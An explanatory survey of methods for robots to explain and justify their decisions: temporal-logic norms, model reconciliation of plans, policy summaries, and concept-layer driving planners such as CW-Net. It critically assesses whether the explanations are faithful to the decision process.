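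These results are about how trustworthy a robot seems. They give no reason to think a false justification would have worked less well, and the supplier's spokesman could use the same technique. This makes it even more important that a justification come from the calculation that produced the decision.

### Computing a justification from written norms

One way to ensure this is to write the norms into the robot's software and have it use them to choose its actions and to answer questions about those actions. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built such a system and demonstrated it on a simulated shopping trip. A person wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It could take both without paying, but it has a rule against stealing.

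Kasenberg and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They use a version of their own in which the software can count how many objects a rule fails for. The two rules are:

- ⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- ⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The letter o stands for any object for sale, and the angle brackets make the software count each object separately. The upper rule forbids leaving the shop with anything the robot has not bought. The lower rule is that the robot should leave with everything.

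The violation cost of a sequence of actions for a given rule is the number of objects for which the rule fails. If the robot buys the glasses and leaves, it doesn't break the rule against stealing, but it breaks the other rule once because it left the watch behind. If it picks up both, pays only for the watch and leaves, it breaks the rule against stealing once and doesn't break the other.

The designers give every rule a weight and a priority so that the software can compare such costs. When rules have the same priority, the software multiplies each cost by the rule's weight and adds the results. When their priorities differ, no gain on the lower rule can make up for breaking the higher one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot buys one item and leaves.

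When someone asks why the robot did something, the software first checks whether the robot did it. For example, if asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. The software then checks whether the robot could have acted differently. If so, the software constructs another sequence of actions that fits the alternative in the question and compares the violation costs of the two sequences.

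If someone asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the software finds the sequence of actions in which the robot steals the glasses. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules". The person can then ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, since buying the watch would have been just as good.

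The software produces these sentences by translating the logic into English step by step. For the rule against stealing, it moves the "not" to the front and turns the joined conditions into phrases beginning with "while" and "which". It replaces the letter o with "any thing" and drops "eventually", because English speakers usually take it for granted. It then fits the clause into a sentence template that uses "must" for a rule or "could have" for an alternative.

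The search robot might use the same method to settle a conflict between norms of equal priority. Suppose one norm, with a weight of 5, forbids driving over any section of floor marked as weak, and another, with a weight of 2, requires the robot to search every room before its battery runs out. If the robot went north, it could search every room but would drive over one weak section. If it went east, it would avoid the weak section but leave two rooms unsearched.

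| Route | Weak sections crossed × 5 | Rooms left unsearched × 2 | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0 × 5 = 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |
| North | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 5 |

The robot goes east. If the operator asks why it did not go north, the robot can answer that driving over the weak section would have been worse than leaving two rooms unsearched. This answer is faithful because the same weights determined the robot's choice, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. If each unsearched room had a weight of 3 instead of 2, the weights for going east would total 6 and the robot would go north. If the designers had instead given the floor norm a higher priority, the robot would go east even if that left fifty rooms unsearched.

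Kasenberg and colleagues tested the shopping robot's answers on 89 people recruited online. Each participant read five dialogues in one of three versions. One version used the system's own answers. Another gave only a general statement, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and a third inserted barely translated logic into the sentences. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

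The system's own answers scored higher than both other versions on the two questions about understanding. On trust, they clearly beat the version with raw logic, but the difference from the general statement was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), although Kasenberg and colleagues describe their hypotheses as confirmed. The test gives good evidence that people find such answers clearer, and weaker evidence that naming the rules makes them trust the robot more. Participants rated their own understanding, and the study did not test whether they could predict what the robot would do next.

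### Where written norms run out

The system assumes that the robot has already found the best sequence of actions for its rules. No alternative can therefore turn out better, so the robot can never conclude that it should have done something else. This assumption is reasonable in a small simulated shop. In a damaged building, the planner may run out of time or work from a bad map, and a robot that cannot identify its own mistakes is an unreliable source on whether it chose well.

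The method also requires the robot to know exactly what each action will do. The floor in the example had to be marked either weak or sound, because the method cannot represent a 10% chance of collapse. Kasenberg and colleagues call this assumption restrictive. If actions had uncertain outcomes, the robot might have to compare its action with many possible outcomes of each alternative, and they leave open how it should explain a bad result that was due to bad luck.

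Unwritten norms cause a different problem. Suppose the robot drives over a firefighter's hose when it could have gone around it without violating either of its norms. If its software can represent the hose, the robot will answer that it could have avoided the hose without breaking more important rules. This answer is accurate but will probably make the firefighter angrier, because he expected the robot to know not to drive over a hose in use, a rule his team had never needed to state.

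Writing more norms helps only if people agree on how much each one should count. The search robot can report that a weak section counts for 5 and an unsearched room for 2, but an injured person's family might dispute those numbers. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets a user add or remove norms in ordinary language and ask what effect a hypothetical change would have. An operator with such a tool could discover that the turn east depended on a norm she rejects. She still would not know whether she or the designers were right, and a rescue service might not want every operator to be able to delete the rule about floors.

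Robots that learn from examples may have no written norms to consult. Engineers could still write some and count how often the robot violates them. A low count over many varied trials would help justify using the robot. But if someone asked the robot why it had turned east and it cited those norms, it would be citing rules that played no part in its decision to turn.

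## Working out an explanation from the robot's plan

The shopping robot's answers depended on what someone asked, but not on what that person already knew. An operator who expects a different route often has a different picture of the building, and a robot with a planner can use the difference to decide what to tell her. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed giving the robot two models of the task, its own and an estimate of the person's. In their method, called model reconciliation, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model too. Earlier planning software mostly explained a plan using only its own model, which they compare to a soliloquy. That may suit an engineer who knows the software well, but it doesn't suit the woman in the van,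 because it doesn't account for her old map.

### Three corridors

Suppose three corridors lead from the stairwell to an unsearched room. The operator thinks that corridor A is open and takes 4 minutes, that B is open and takes 7, and that C would take 5 but is locked. So she expects the robot to take A. But the robot has found that rubble blocks A and that C is unlocked but flooded, so it takes B.

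A planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions, each with its cost, its effects and the conditions it needs. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the robot can't carry the plan out or it misses the goal. Write R for the robot's model, H for its estimate of the person's model, cost(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and best(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. Then:

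- The robot's plan is optimal in its own model: cost(π, R) = best(R).
- The plan needs explaining if cost(π, H) > best(H). Here 7 > 4.
- A set of corrections E explains it completely if cost(π, H + E) = best(H + E).

Every correction has to bring the operator's model, H, closer to the robot's model, R, so the robot cannot tell the operator anything that R contradicts. The shortest set of corrections that meets the last condition is called a minimally complete explanation. The two models of the corridors differ in three facts, so the robot can choose among eight sets of corrections, counting the empty set.

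| What the robot tells her | Best route in her corrected model | Is B explained? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, 4 minutes | No |
| A is blocked | B, 7 minutes | Yes |
| C is unlocked | A, 4 minutes | No |
| C is flooded | A, 4 minutes | No |
| A is blocked, C is unlocked | C, 5 minutes | No |
| A is blocked, C is flooded | B, 7 minutes | Yes |
| C is unlocked, C is flooded | A, 4 minutes | No |
| All three | B, 7 minutes | Yes |

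"A is blocked" is the shortest explanation that works. But if a firefighter later radios that C is unlocked, the operator will think the robot should have taken C and saved two minutes. The explanation no longer works, even though it and the firefighter's report are both true. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is "A is blocked, and C is flooded".

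To find the minimal explanation, the software starts from the operator's model, tries each correction on its own, and plans again in each corrected model. It stops when the robot's plan is the best one in a corrected model. If no single correction works, it tries pairs, and so on. This method is A* search, which extends the most promising candidate first, in this case the one with the fewest corrections. To save time, the software first tries corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the operator expects, so it tries the rubble in A before anything about C.

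The search for a monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's own model and putting the operator's mistakes back one at a time. If the model again shows C as locked, B is still the best route. If it shows C as dry instead, C becomes the best route, and if it shows A as clear, A does. The lock is therefore the only mistake the robot can safely leave uncorrected. The software must also rule out any combination containing a mistake it has already found unsafe. Otherwise it would accept a model in which C is both locked and dry, because B is the best route there, and return to the fragile explanation "A is blocked".

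The original paper illustrates the same problem with Fetch, a real wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this may wonder why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room, and "driving requires a tucked arm" explains it. If she then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate step to lower it, and the plan will look wrong again. The explanation that still holds after she learns this is that tucking the arm lowers the torso and driving requires a lowered torso. It doesn't include the short answer, so a robot that starts with the short answer and adds to it may say more than it needs to.

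How much shorter a minimal explanation is than a full list of the model differences depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on three standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the simulated person's model. In a planetary rover problem with 10 differences between the models, one or two corrections were enough. In a delivery problem with 5 differences, the robot had to mention 4 or 5. The search time rose steeply with the number of differences. Random deletions also may not resemble real misunderstandings.

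Some methods take less computation because they need no search. The robot can list every difference, which always gives a complete explanation but can give a very long one. Or it can mention only the differences that concern actions in its own plan. In the corridor example, it would then have nothing to mention, because it and the operator agree about corridor B.

### What agreement on a plan leaves out

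"A is blocked" leaves the operator believing that C is locked. If she needs a second way in, she may send a firefighter to C with bolt cutters, and he will find an open door and deep water. The explanation also omits the water at C, which was part of the reason for the decision, since the robot would have taken C if it had been dry. The method evaluates an explanation by how it changes the listener's model, so it can omit a cause of the choice when the listener has a false belief that leads to the same conclusion.

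There can also be several minimal explanations. If corridor A had both rubble and a gas leak, mentioning either would be enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, points out that users value such corrections differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent, so the robot can't choose between them just by counting corrections.

The method corrects the person's model but not the robot's, which is a more serious limitation if the explanation is meant as a justification. Suppose the robot's laser registers hanging dust as an obstacle when corridor A is in fact clear. The robot will tell the operator that A is blocked, she will replace a true belief with a false one, and both will agree that B is the best route. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might dispute an explanation and get the robot's model changed instead,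 but their method doesn't do this. The operator therefore needs to see the laser scan as well as hear the conclusion.

The method also assumes that the operator can plan as well as the robot. She can do this with three corridors, but with twelve rooms and two batteries she might know every fact and still not see why the plan is best. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) suggests letting her name the alternative she had in mind, simplifying the problem, or showing her one example of a worse plan.

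*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) relies on the operator's questions instead of correcting her model. If she asks why the robot did not go through A, the question becomes a constraint, and the planner looks for the best plan that does go through A. She can then compare that plan with the robot's, or learn that no such plan exists. However, she has to think of the right question herself, and she would have no reason to ask about C because she thinks it is locked.

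### How people explain a route on a map

In a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these explanations on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot. Each saw 12 pairs of maps, with each pair made up of an accurate map showing a planned route and an outdated map. They marked up the outdated map to convince a teammate that the route would work and was the best available.

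Twelve participants had no limit on what they could mark, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such explanations, but these participants tended to do so only when told to be brief. Those without a limit may have listed everything because the maps did not differ very much and nobody was in a hurry. Participants were also more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added remarks, such as a comparison of the costs of two routes.

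One kind of explanation was even shorter, and the theory had not predicted it. If the robot had already driven through a corridor that the teammate thought was blocked, some participants saw no need to mention that the corridor was clear, because the teammate could infer this. An operator who watches the video feed may need less explanation after a decision than before it.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the operator in a game. They saw a possibly outdated map and the robot's route, and had to say whether the route was the best one or merely one that would work. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without losing points. They also believed they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although the game contained no such routes. Higher scores brought a bonus of up to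 $10.

Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and the majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. However, after a minimal or a full explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so someone who simply believed the robot would have scored as well as someone who checked the map. The explanations that covered only the plan's actions are a better test, because on some maps they showed only that the route would work. Participants usually judged those correctly too. But every explanation in the game was true, so the experiment could not show whether people would notice a false one.

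*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites map studies of this kind as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. That seems fair for routes on a map, where a blocked corridor is easy to draw and understand. People may find it harder to use a correction about how the robot's own body works, like the one about Fetch's torso.

### Doing what the person expects

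A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by taking the route the operator expects, as Sakai and Nagai suggested for rescue teams that have no time to talk. In the corridor example it can't, because A is blocked. But if the rubble were passable and A took 12 minutes, the robot could choose between 7 minutes with an explanation and 12 minutes without one.

The 2018 game allows a rough estimate of this trade-off. Some of its routes were the best in the robot's model, some were the ones a participant would expect from their own map, and others were a compromise. The best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, compared with 8.5 and one for the compromises. The expected routes needed no explanation, but their cost was 16, almost three times that of the best routes.

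The better choice depends on how much attention and radio time each correction takes. The table adds this to the route cost.

| Route | Total if a correction costs 1 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 8 | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| Compromise | 9.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| As the person expects | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The robot should take its own best route and explain it if the penalty for a correction is less than 2. It should do what the person expects only if the penalty is more than 7.5. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages behind them come from different sets of maps.

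Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best on their own map, though they asked much more often about the other routes. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to people's imperfect planning. Their exact rates are doubtful, because they count 382 cases in which a route needed explaining, but 27 people with 12 maps each would give only 324 cases. The participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so the right penalty for a correction probably differs from person to person.

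Taking the expected route has another drawback, which isn't included in the figures. The operator never learns about the rubble, so her map is still wrong when she plans the next search. The robot would also struggle to defend the choice afterwards. "I took the slow way because you expected it" is a faithful explanation, and an operator with three other robots to watch might accept it, but the family of someone lying in the room would not.

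### Describing a policy in words

Model reconciliation explains a single plan, but an operator who will work with a robot for a month may care more about how it behaves in general. Some robots also follow a policy rather than a plan. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer general and specific questions about it.

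The robot logs each state it has been in and the action it took there. Its engineers supply a list of named features, each of which is true or false in a given state. "Battery low", for instance, might be true below 20% charge. When someone asks when the robot takes a certain action, the software collects the states in which the robot took that action and looks for the shortest combination of features that covers those states and no others. It then puts the combination into a sentence.

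Suppose the search robot's log covers every combination of three features, and the operator asks when it turns back.

| Weak floor ahead | Battery low | Far from the exit | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Turns back |
| Yes | Yes | No | Turns back |
| Yes | No | Yes | Turns back |
| Yes | No | No | Turns back |
| No | Yes | Yes | Turns back |
| No | Yes | No | Carries on |
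| No | No | Yes | Carries on |
| No | No | No | Carries on |

The software can shorten the explanation by merging rows, because reading out all five in which the robot turns back would be accurate but tedious. The first two rows differ only in the distance to the exit, so the distance doesn't matter there and the software can merge them. It can merge the next two in the same way, then merge the two results because the battery doesn't matter either, which leaves "weak floor ahead". The fifth row differs from the first only in the floor, so merging those two gives "battery low and far from the exit". The robot can then say, "I turn back when the floor ahead is weak, or when my battery is low and I am far from the exit."

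The same description can answer a contrastive question. If the operator asks why the robot did not turn back when its battery was low, the robot can reply that it was close to the exit. The description can also help her find a fault. If it showed that the robot turns back whenever its left camera is wet, she would know what to have repaired without reading any code. Hayes and Shah applied their system to controllers with hand-written rules and to controllers that had learned by trial and error, some using deep neural networks. They report that it helps non-experts diagnose faults.

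A summary can only describe a policy using the conditions on the list of names. A learned policy might be reacting to glare on wet concrete, which is not on the list. If the wet floors in the log were also the weak ones, the summary would give "weak floor" as the condition, which would fit every entry but wrongly predict what the robot does at the next dry, weak floor. The summary also gives no reason for the action, as Sakai and Nagai noted of policies in general.

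Other methods show the person examples instead of sentences. Some show the robot's action in a few informative states and leave the person to infer how it acts in others. Sreedharan and colleagues note that these methods generally assume the person already understands the task correctly. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) adds erroneous examples and has learners explain to themselves what they see. It then tests whether people can predict what the robot will do, the kind of test Langley and colleagues had asked for.

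### Guessing what the person believes

Unlike a policy summary, which can be the same for everyone, model reconciliation has to start from what a particular listener believes, and the robot cannot look that up. The 2017 paper assumes that the robot has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own, but acknowledges that in practice the robot would have to learn it. Later work often keeps a version of this assumption. For example, *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives the robot a model that approximates the person's actual one.

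If the robot knows which of the person's beliefs it is unsure about, it can plan for all the possibilities. Sreedharan and colleagues assign each of these uncertain beliefs a probability. With k uncertain beliefs, the person might have any of 2ᵏ models, and the robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the operator believes A is open and, independently, a 70% chance that she believes C is locked. It is certain she hasn't heard about the flood. Saying nothing works only if she knows about the rubble and thinks C is locked, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. "A is blocked" works whenever she thinks C is locked, so its robustness is 0.7. "A is blocked, and C is flooded" works whatever she believes, so its robustness is 1. This last kind of explanation is called conformant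 and could also serve several listeners with different beliefs.

To find a conformant explanation, the robot can check two models instead of every possible one. In the first, everything doubtful makes the task as easy as possible, and in the second, as hard as possible. If the robot's plan is the best one in the easy model, where alternative plans are easiest to carry out, and still works in the hard model, it is the best plan in all the models in between. In the corridor example, A and C are both open in the easy model. Once the robot has mentioned the rubble and the flood, B becomes the best route in the easy model, and it is still passable in the hard one.

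A conformant explanation can tell people things they already know. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' rescue examples, the robot tells its commander that clearing a passage requires working hands, which she already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask first what she knows. If she says she knows that a certain path has collapsed, the robot may not need to explain anything.

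Asking does not always save time. In the corridor example, the robot could ask, "Do you think C is locked?" If she says yes, "A is blocked" is enough; otherwise the robot has to mention the flood too. This reduces the average explanation from 2 facts to 1.3, but adds a question and an answer to the exchange. If she says yes, the robot also knows for certain that she is wrong about C and doesn't correct her. Sreedharan and colleagues recognise that using a person's ignorance to keep an explanation short could count as lying by omission. If the team may need corridor C within the hour, it would be better for the robot to mention the flood anyway.

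When the robot has no estimate of what an observer believes, it can learn a substitute from other people. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) trains a program on people's feedback about a robot's actions to predict how an explanation will affect an observer. This should work if the eventual user resembles the people who gave the feedback, but an operator who used to work in the building probably doesn't.

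A person's question can also reveal what they believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this to explain the behavior of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, intended for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model identifies the object and the action in the question, then searches the robot's records step by step. It checks whether the records include that kind of object, whether the robot can in fact do the action now, whether it has located the object in the room, and whether some condition for the action is missing. The system gives the first mismatch that accounts for the problem as its explanation.

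The user can then dispute the robot's explanation, which the original method did not allow. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. The example of the dust in corridor A needed this kind of correction, but it also allows a mistaken user to give the robot a false belief.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. The system explained missing objects correctly every time and missing conditions 79% of the time. Many of its errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for missing conditions to 92%. One of the researchers and the language model used in the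 system both marked the answers, and their marks agreed closely. The evaluation measured how well the answers matched the robot's records, but no users took part, so it didn't test whether the answers helped anyone.

A robot can learn only a little about what an operator believes from her question. When she asks "Why not A?", the robot can infer that she thinks A is open, but not what she believes about C, so it will probably give the fragile answer.

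All these methods give the robot a limited theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to someone else. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that researchers should judge such robots by the standards of explanation research. They applied seven standards from an existing framework to eight studies published between 2020 and 2025. Under these standards, an explanation should be brief, believable, available for every relevant case, faithful to the decision process, stable under small changes in the input, consistent across similar cases and practical to compute. All eight studies had assessed whether explanations were brief and believable, but none had assessed whether they were faithful or available for every relevant case.

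Their scoring is crude. It counts any experiment with people as assessing brevity and believability, and any with at least 100 participants as assessing stability and consistency, though a large sample does not show that an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. The gap on faithfulness is still a concern, because a robot that models its listener well is good at finding an explanation she will believe, and an experiment that measures only her belief does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

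Model reconciliation has an advantage here because every correction comes from the model that the planner uses. But an explanation can prove that B is the best route without reporting how the planner chose it. A planner that rejected A and took the next corridor on its list, without ever evaluating C, would also have chosen B. In that case, "C is flooded" would be true but would have played no part in the decision.

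The robot's model of the operator needs its own test. Experimenters could ask the operator to draw the route she expects before she hears any explanation, then compare it with the route the model predicted she would draw. If the model predicted route A but she drew route C, telling her that A is blocked will not explain why the robot did not take C.

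## Building explanations into a neural network that drives

The search robot could report that corridor A was blocked because its planner stored that fact as a separate entry. A neural network that has learned to drive represents the road ahead as long lists of unlabeled numbers, which are harder to turn into an explanation. One remedy is to add a concept layer, whose units engineers train to represent named things such as "close to cyclist", and to make the network base its decisions on that layer.

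Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional built explanations into a planner and put it on a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, fits around an already trained planner. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. Concept layers are older than CW-Net. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes and then derive their answer from those attributes alone, date from 2020, and *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024) used one to predict a car's control commands and explain them.

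### A new layer between the scene and the choice

The original planner works with a set of candidate trajectories, which are paths the car could follow next. An encoder turns the scene and each candidate into a list of numbers. A reward layer turns each list into a single number, the reward, and the planner chooses the candidate with the highest one. If zᵢ is the encoder's list for candidate i, then:

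- Original planner: rewardᵢ = R(zᵢ)
- CW-Net: conceptsᵢ = C(zᵢ), and rewardᵢ = R′(conceptsᵢ)

The concept layer C replaces the old reward layer R, and a new reward layer R′ takes only the concepts as input. Training does not change the rest of the planner. The concept values must differ between candidate trajectories, or every trajectory would get the same reward.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), the team trained the concept layer on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained the network to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving performance differs from that of leading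 planners by under 1%.

Suppose a car is choosing whether to continue or stop, and the new reward layer multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Value if the car carries on | Value if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Close to cyclist | −8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Making progress | +6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
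| **Reward** | | **−3.8** | **−2.8** |

The car stops. It would have carried on if the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" in the first column had been below 0.8. This counterfactual answers the contrastive question "why stop and not carry on?" using the numbers that produced the choice.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", and that this gives certain guarantees about its explanations. The guarantee is that the scene can affect the planner's choice only by changing a concept value, so if every value stays the same, the choice does too. After-the-fact methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image most strongly associated with an output, do not provide this guarantee.

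That advantage is real but limited. One limit is that the tallest bar on a dashboard of concepts may not have affected the decision, so finding what did requires comparing the candidates. If "close to cyclist" in the example were 0.95 for both candidates, its bar would be taller than the one for "approaching stopped vehicle" in both cases, but it would lower each reward by 7.6 points and leave the gap between them at exactly 1.

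The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a unit responds to what its label describes. A unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" might respond to narrow stretches of road, much as a boiler could trigger the variable "person detected", without changing the arithmetic in the table. Units can also carry information that their labels don't describe. A value might drop from 0.90 to 0.85 when the road is wet, and the reward layer could learn to use that drop even though no unit is labeled for rain.

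Finally, the explanation applies to the planner with its new layers. MIT News writes that CW-Net works without altering the original model, which is true of the frozen encoder, but a different reward layer now makes the choice. That choice may nearly always match the old layer's but be computed on a different basis.

### Three stops on a test track

Motional ran CW-Net in a robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a display showing the concepts. The planner was an earlier experimental version with gaps the company knew about.

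In one test, the car stopped near parked cars. According to the 2024 preprint, the display in this test came from a parallel variant of CW-Net, which computed concepts alongside the planner without feeding them into its decision. A concept could therefore appear on the display during the stop without having influenced it. Tomov writes that the explanations "aren't just educated guesses generated after the fact", which is true of the main design but not of this test.

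In another case, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", but no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone shows that the car would stop without it, but not that the stopped-vehicle unit caused the stop. With CW-Net, engineers could check this more directly by replaying the scene with that unit held at a low value and seeing whether the planner still chose to stop. The unit may also have been responding to something else about that stretch of track, in which case its label was misleading. The driver could predict the next stop either way, but an engineer trying to fix the fault would want to know whether the label was right. Even if it was, the supposed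 vehicle explains why the car stopped but was not a good reason to stop, as with the dust that the search robot mistook for a wall.

In the most instructive test, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that it had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed a low value for the cyclist concept, and the driver became more careful around him. Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to use that information. The planner chose trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system overrode them.

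The display therefore explained the planner's trajectory faithfully, but not the vehicle's behavior, because the car never completed that trajectory. A driver who asked why the car had stopped would have found only a hint that the planner was not the reason, and it took a separate investigation to trace the stop to the brake. Tomov's general description, that a concept triggers the car's braking, is wrong about his own best example. Explaining the whole vehicle would also require a record of overrides.

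The low value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a badly trained cyclist unit would show the same low value even if the planner did respond to cyclists, and would alarm the driver for no reason. In the 2024 preprint, the unit's scores for recognising cyclists were close to zero, as one would expect if the encoder received no information about them. The display gave the driver grounds for suspicion but could not settle the matter without the later analysis.

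The track tests involved few drivers and had no comparison group. They show that a concept display can correct a mistaken belief in a real car, but researchers would need larger studies to measure how often it does so and how often it introduces a new mistake.

### Whether people predict the car better

The 2024 preprint reports an online study of how strongly 120 participants agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is large, but people who give up a wrong belief about a car may still be unable to predict what it will do.

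The *Nature* version examines how well people can predict what the car will do. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another analysed responses from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. In the second study, people predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations than with information about speed and steering, including during surprising events.

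The comparison with speed and steering is sensible because it reduces the chance that people did better just because they had more to look at. But it doesn't show whether causal faithfulness helped. The words "close to cyclist" show a viewer where to look, and they might help just as much if they came from a separate program with no connection to the planner. A study could test this by giving one group labels from such a program. It should also include some false labels to see whether people notice.

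The footage came from a car that a person drove manually on public roads in Las Vegas, so participants did not see how the planner handled the consequences of its own choices, and they could not take control of the car. The Rundown, citing the project page, adds that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities and that a production version would have to avoid distracting them. No one has yet established that CW-Net prevents crashes.

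### When a unit does not match its label

The first preprint gives CW-Net's concept precision as 23%, so by this measure more than three in four of its units' positive reports were wrong. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases that the units detect, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that the network separated some concepts poorly. These figures are from the 2024 version, but The Rundown notes that the validation results published with the *Nature* paper still show errors in classifying concepts. MIT News therefore seems to overstate CW-Net's accuracy when it says that the large dataset lets the network identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

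Precision is low partly because some concepts are rare. Suppose a concept applies in 10 of 1,000 scenes, and its unit detects 8 of them but raises a false alarm in 3% of the rest. That makes about 30 false alarms, so precision is 8 in 38, or 21%, even though the unit classifies most scenes correctly. An engineer with a week of recordings can still use such a unit, but a driver who sees a label that is wrong four times out of five will probably learn to ignore it.

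A false alarm in an after-the-fact display misleads only the person reading it, but in CW-Net the false value also enters the reward, so it can change how the car drives. If the units are so often wrong, how can a planner that receives no other input drive almost as well as before?

One possible answer is that the concepts' exact values are still informative when the yes-or-no classification is wrong. Another is that the values carry information that has little to do with their labels, which would make the concept layer a set of ordinary hidden units with names attached. Neither the driving results nor a count of correct labels can show which answer is right.

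### Training concepts to carry the decision

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to measure this problem and eliminate it through training. Julie Shah of MIT is a senior author of both this paper and the one on CW-Net. The new network, CCW-Net, also wraps a frozen network in a concept layer, but it can represent each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single value. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction indicates what form the concept takes. "Climb", for instance, could be gentle or steep. An absent concept should have a vector close to zero, which contributes nothing to the output.

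The training borrows from mediation analysis, a method that medical researchers and economists use to divide an effect among the routes it takes. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in some other way. In CCW-Net, the concepts are the routes. Write M for all the concept vectors together, h(M) for the output they produce, h(0) for the output when every vector is zero, and Δⱼ for the change from h(0) when only concept j is switched on. Training then penalises departures from four conditions:

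- Necessity: if concept j is absent, replacing its vector with one for "present" should leave h(M) unchanged.
- Sufficiency: h(0) plus the Δⱼ of the concepts that are present should equal the expert's output.
- Independence: h(M) − h(0) should equal the sum of all the Δⱼ.
- Presence: each concept that is present should contribute at least an equal share, so if there are n of them, the size of Δⱼ should be at least 1/n of the size of h(M) − h(0).

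The necessity condition requires a vector for "present", but the concept is absent from the scene, so a second model generates the vector. That model has learned what each concept's vector looks like with and without the concept.

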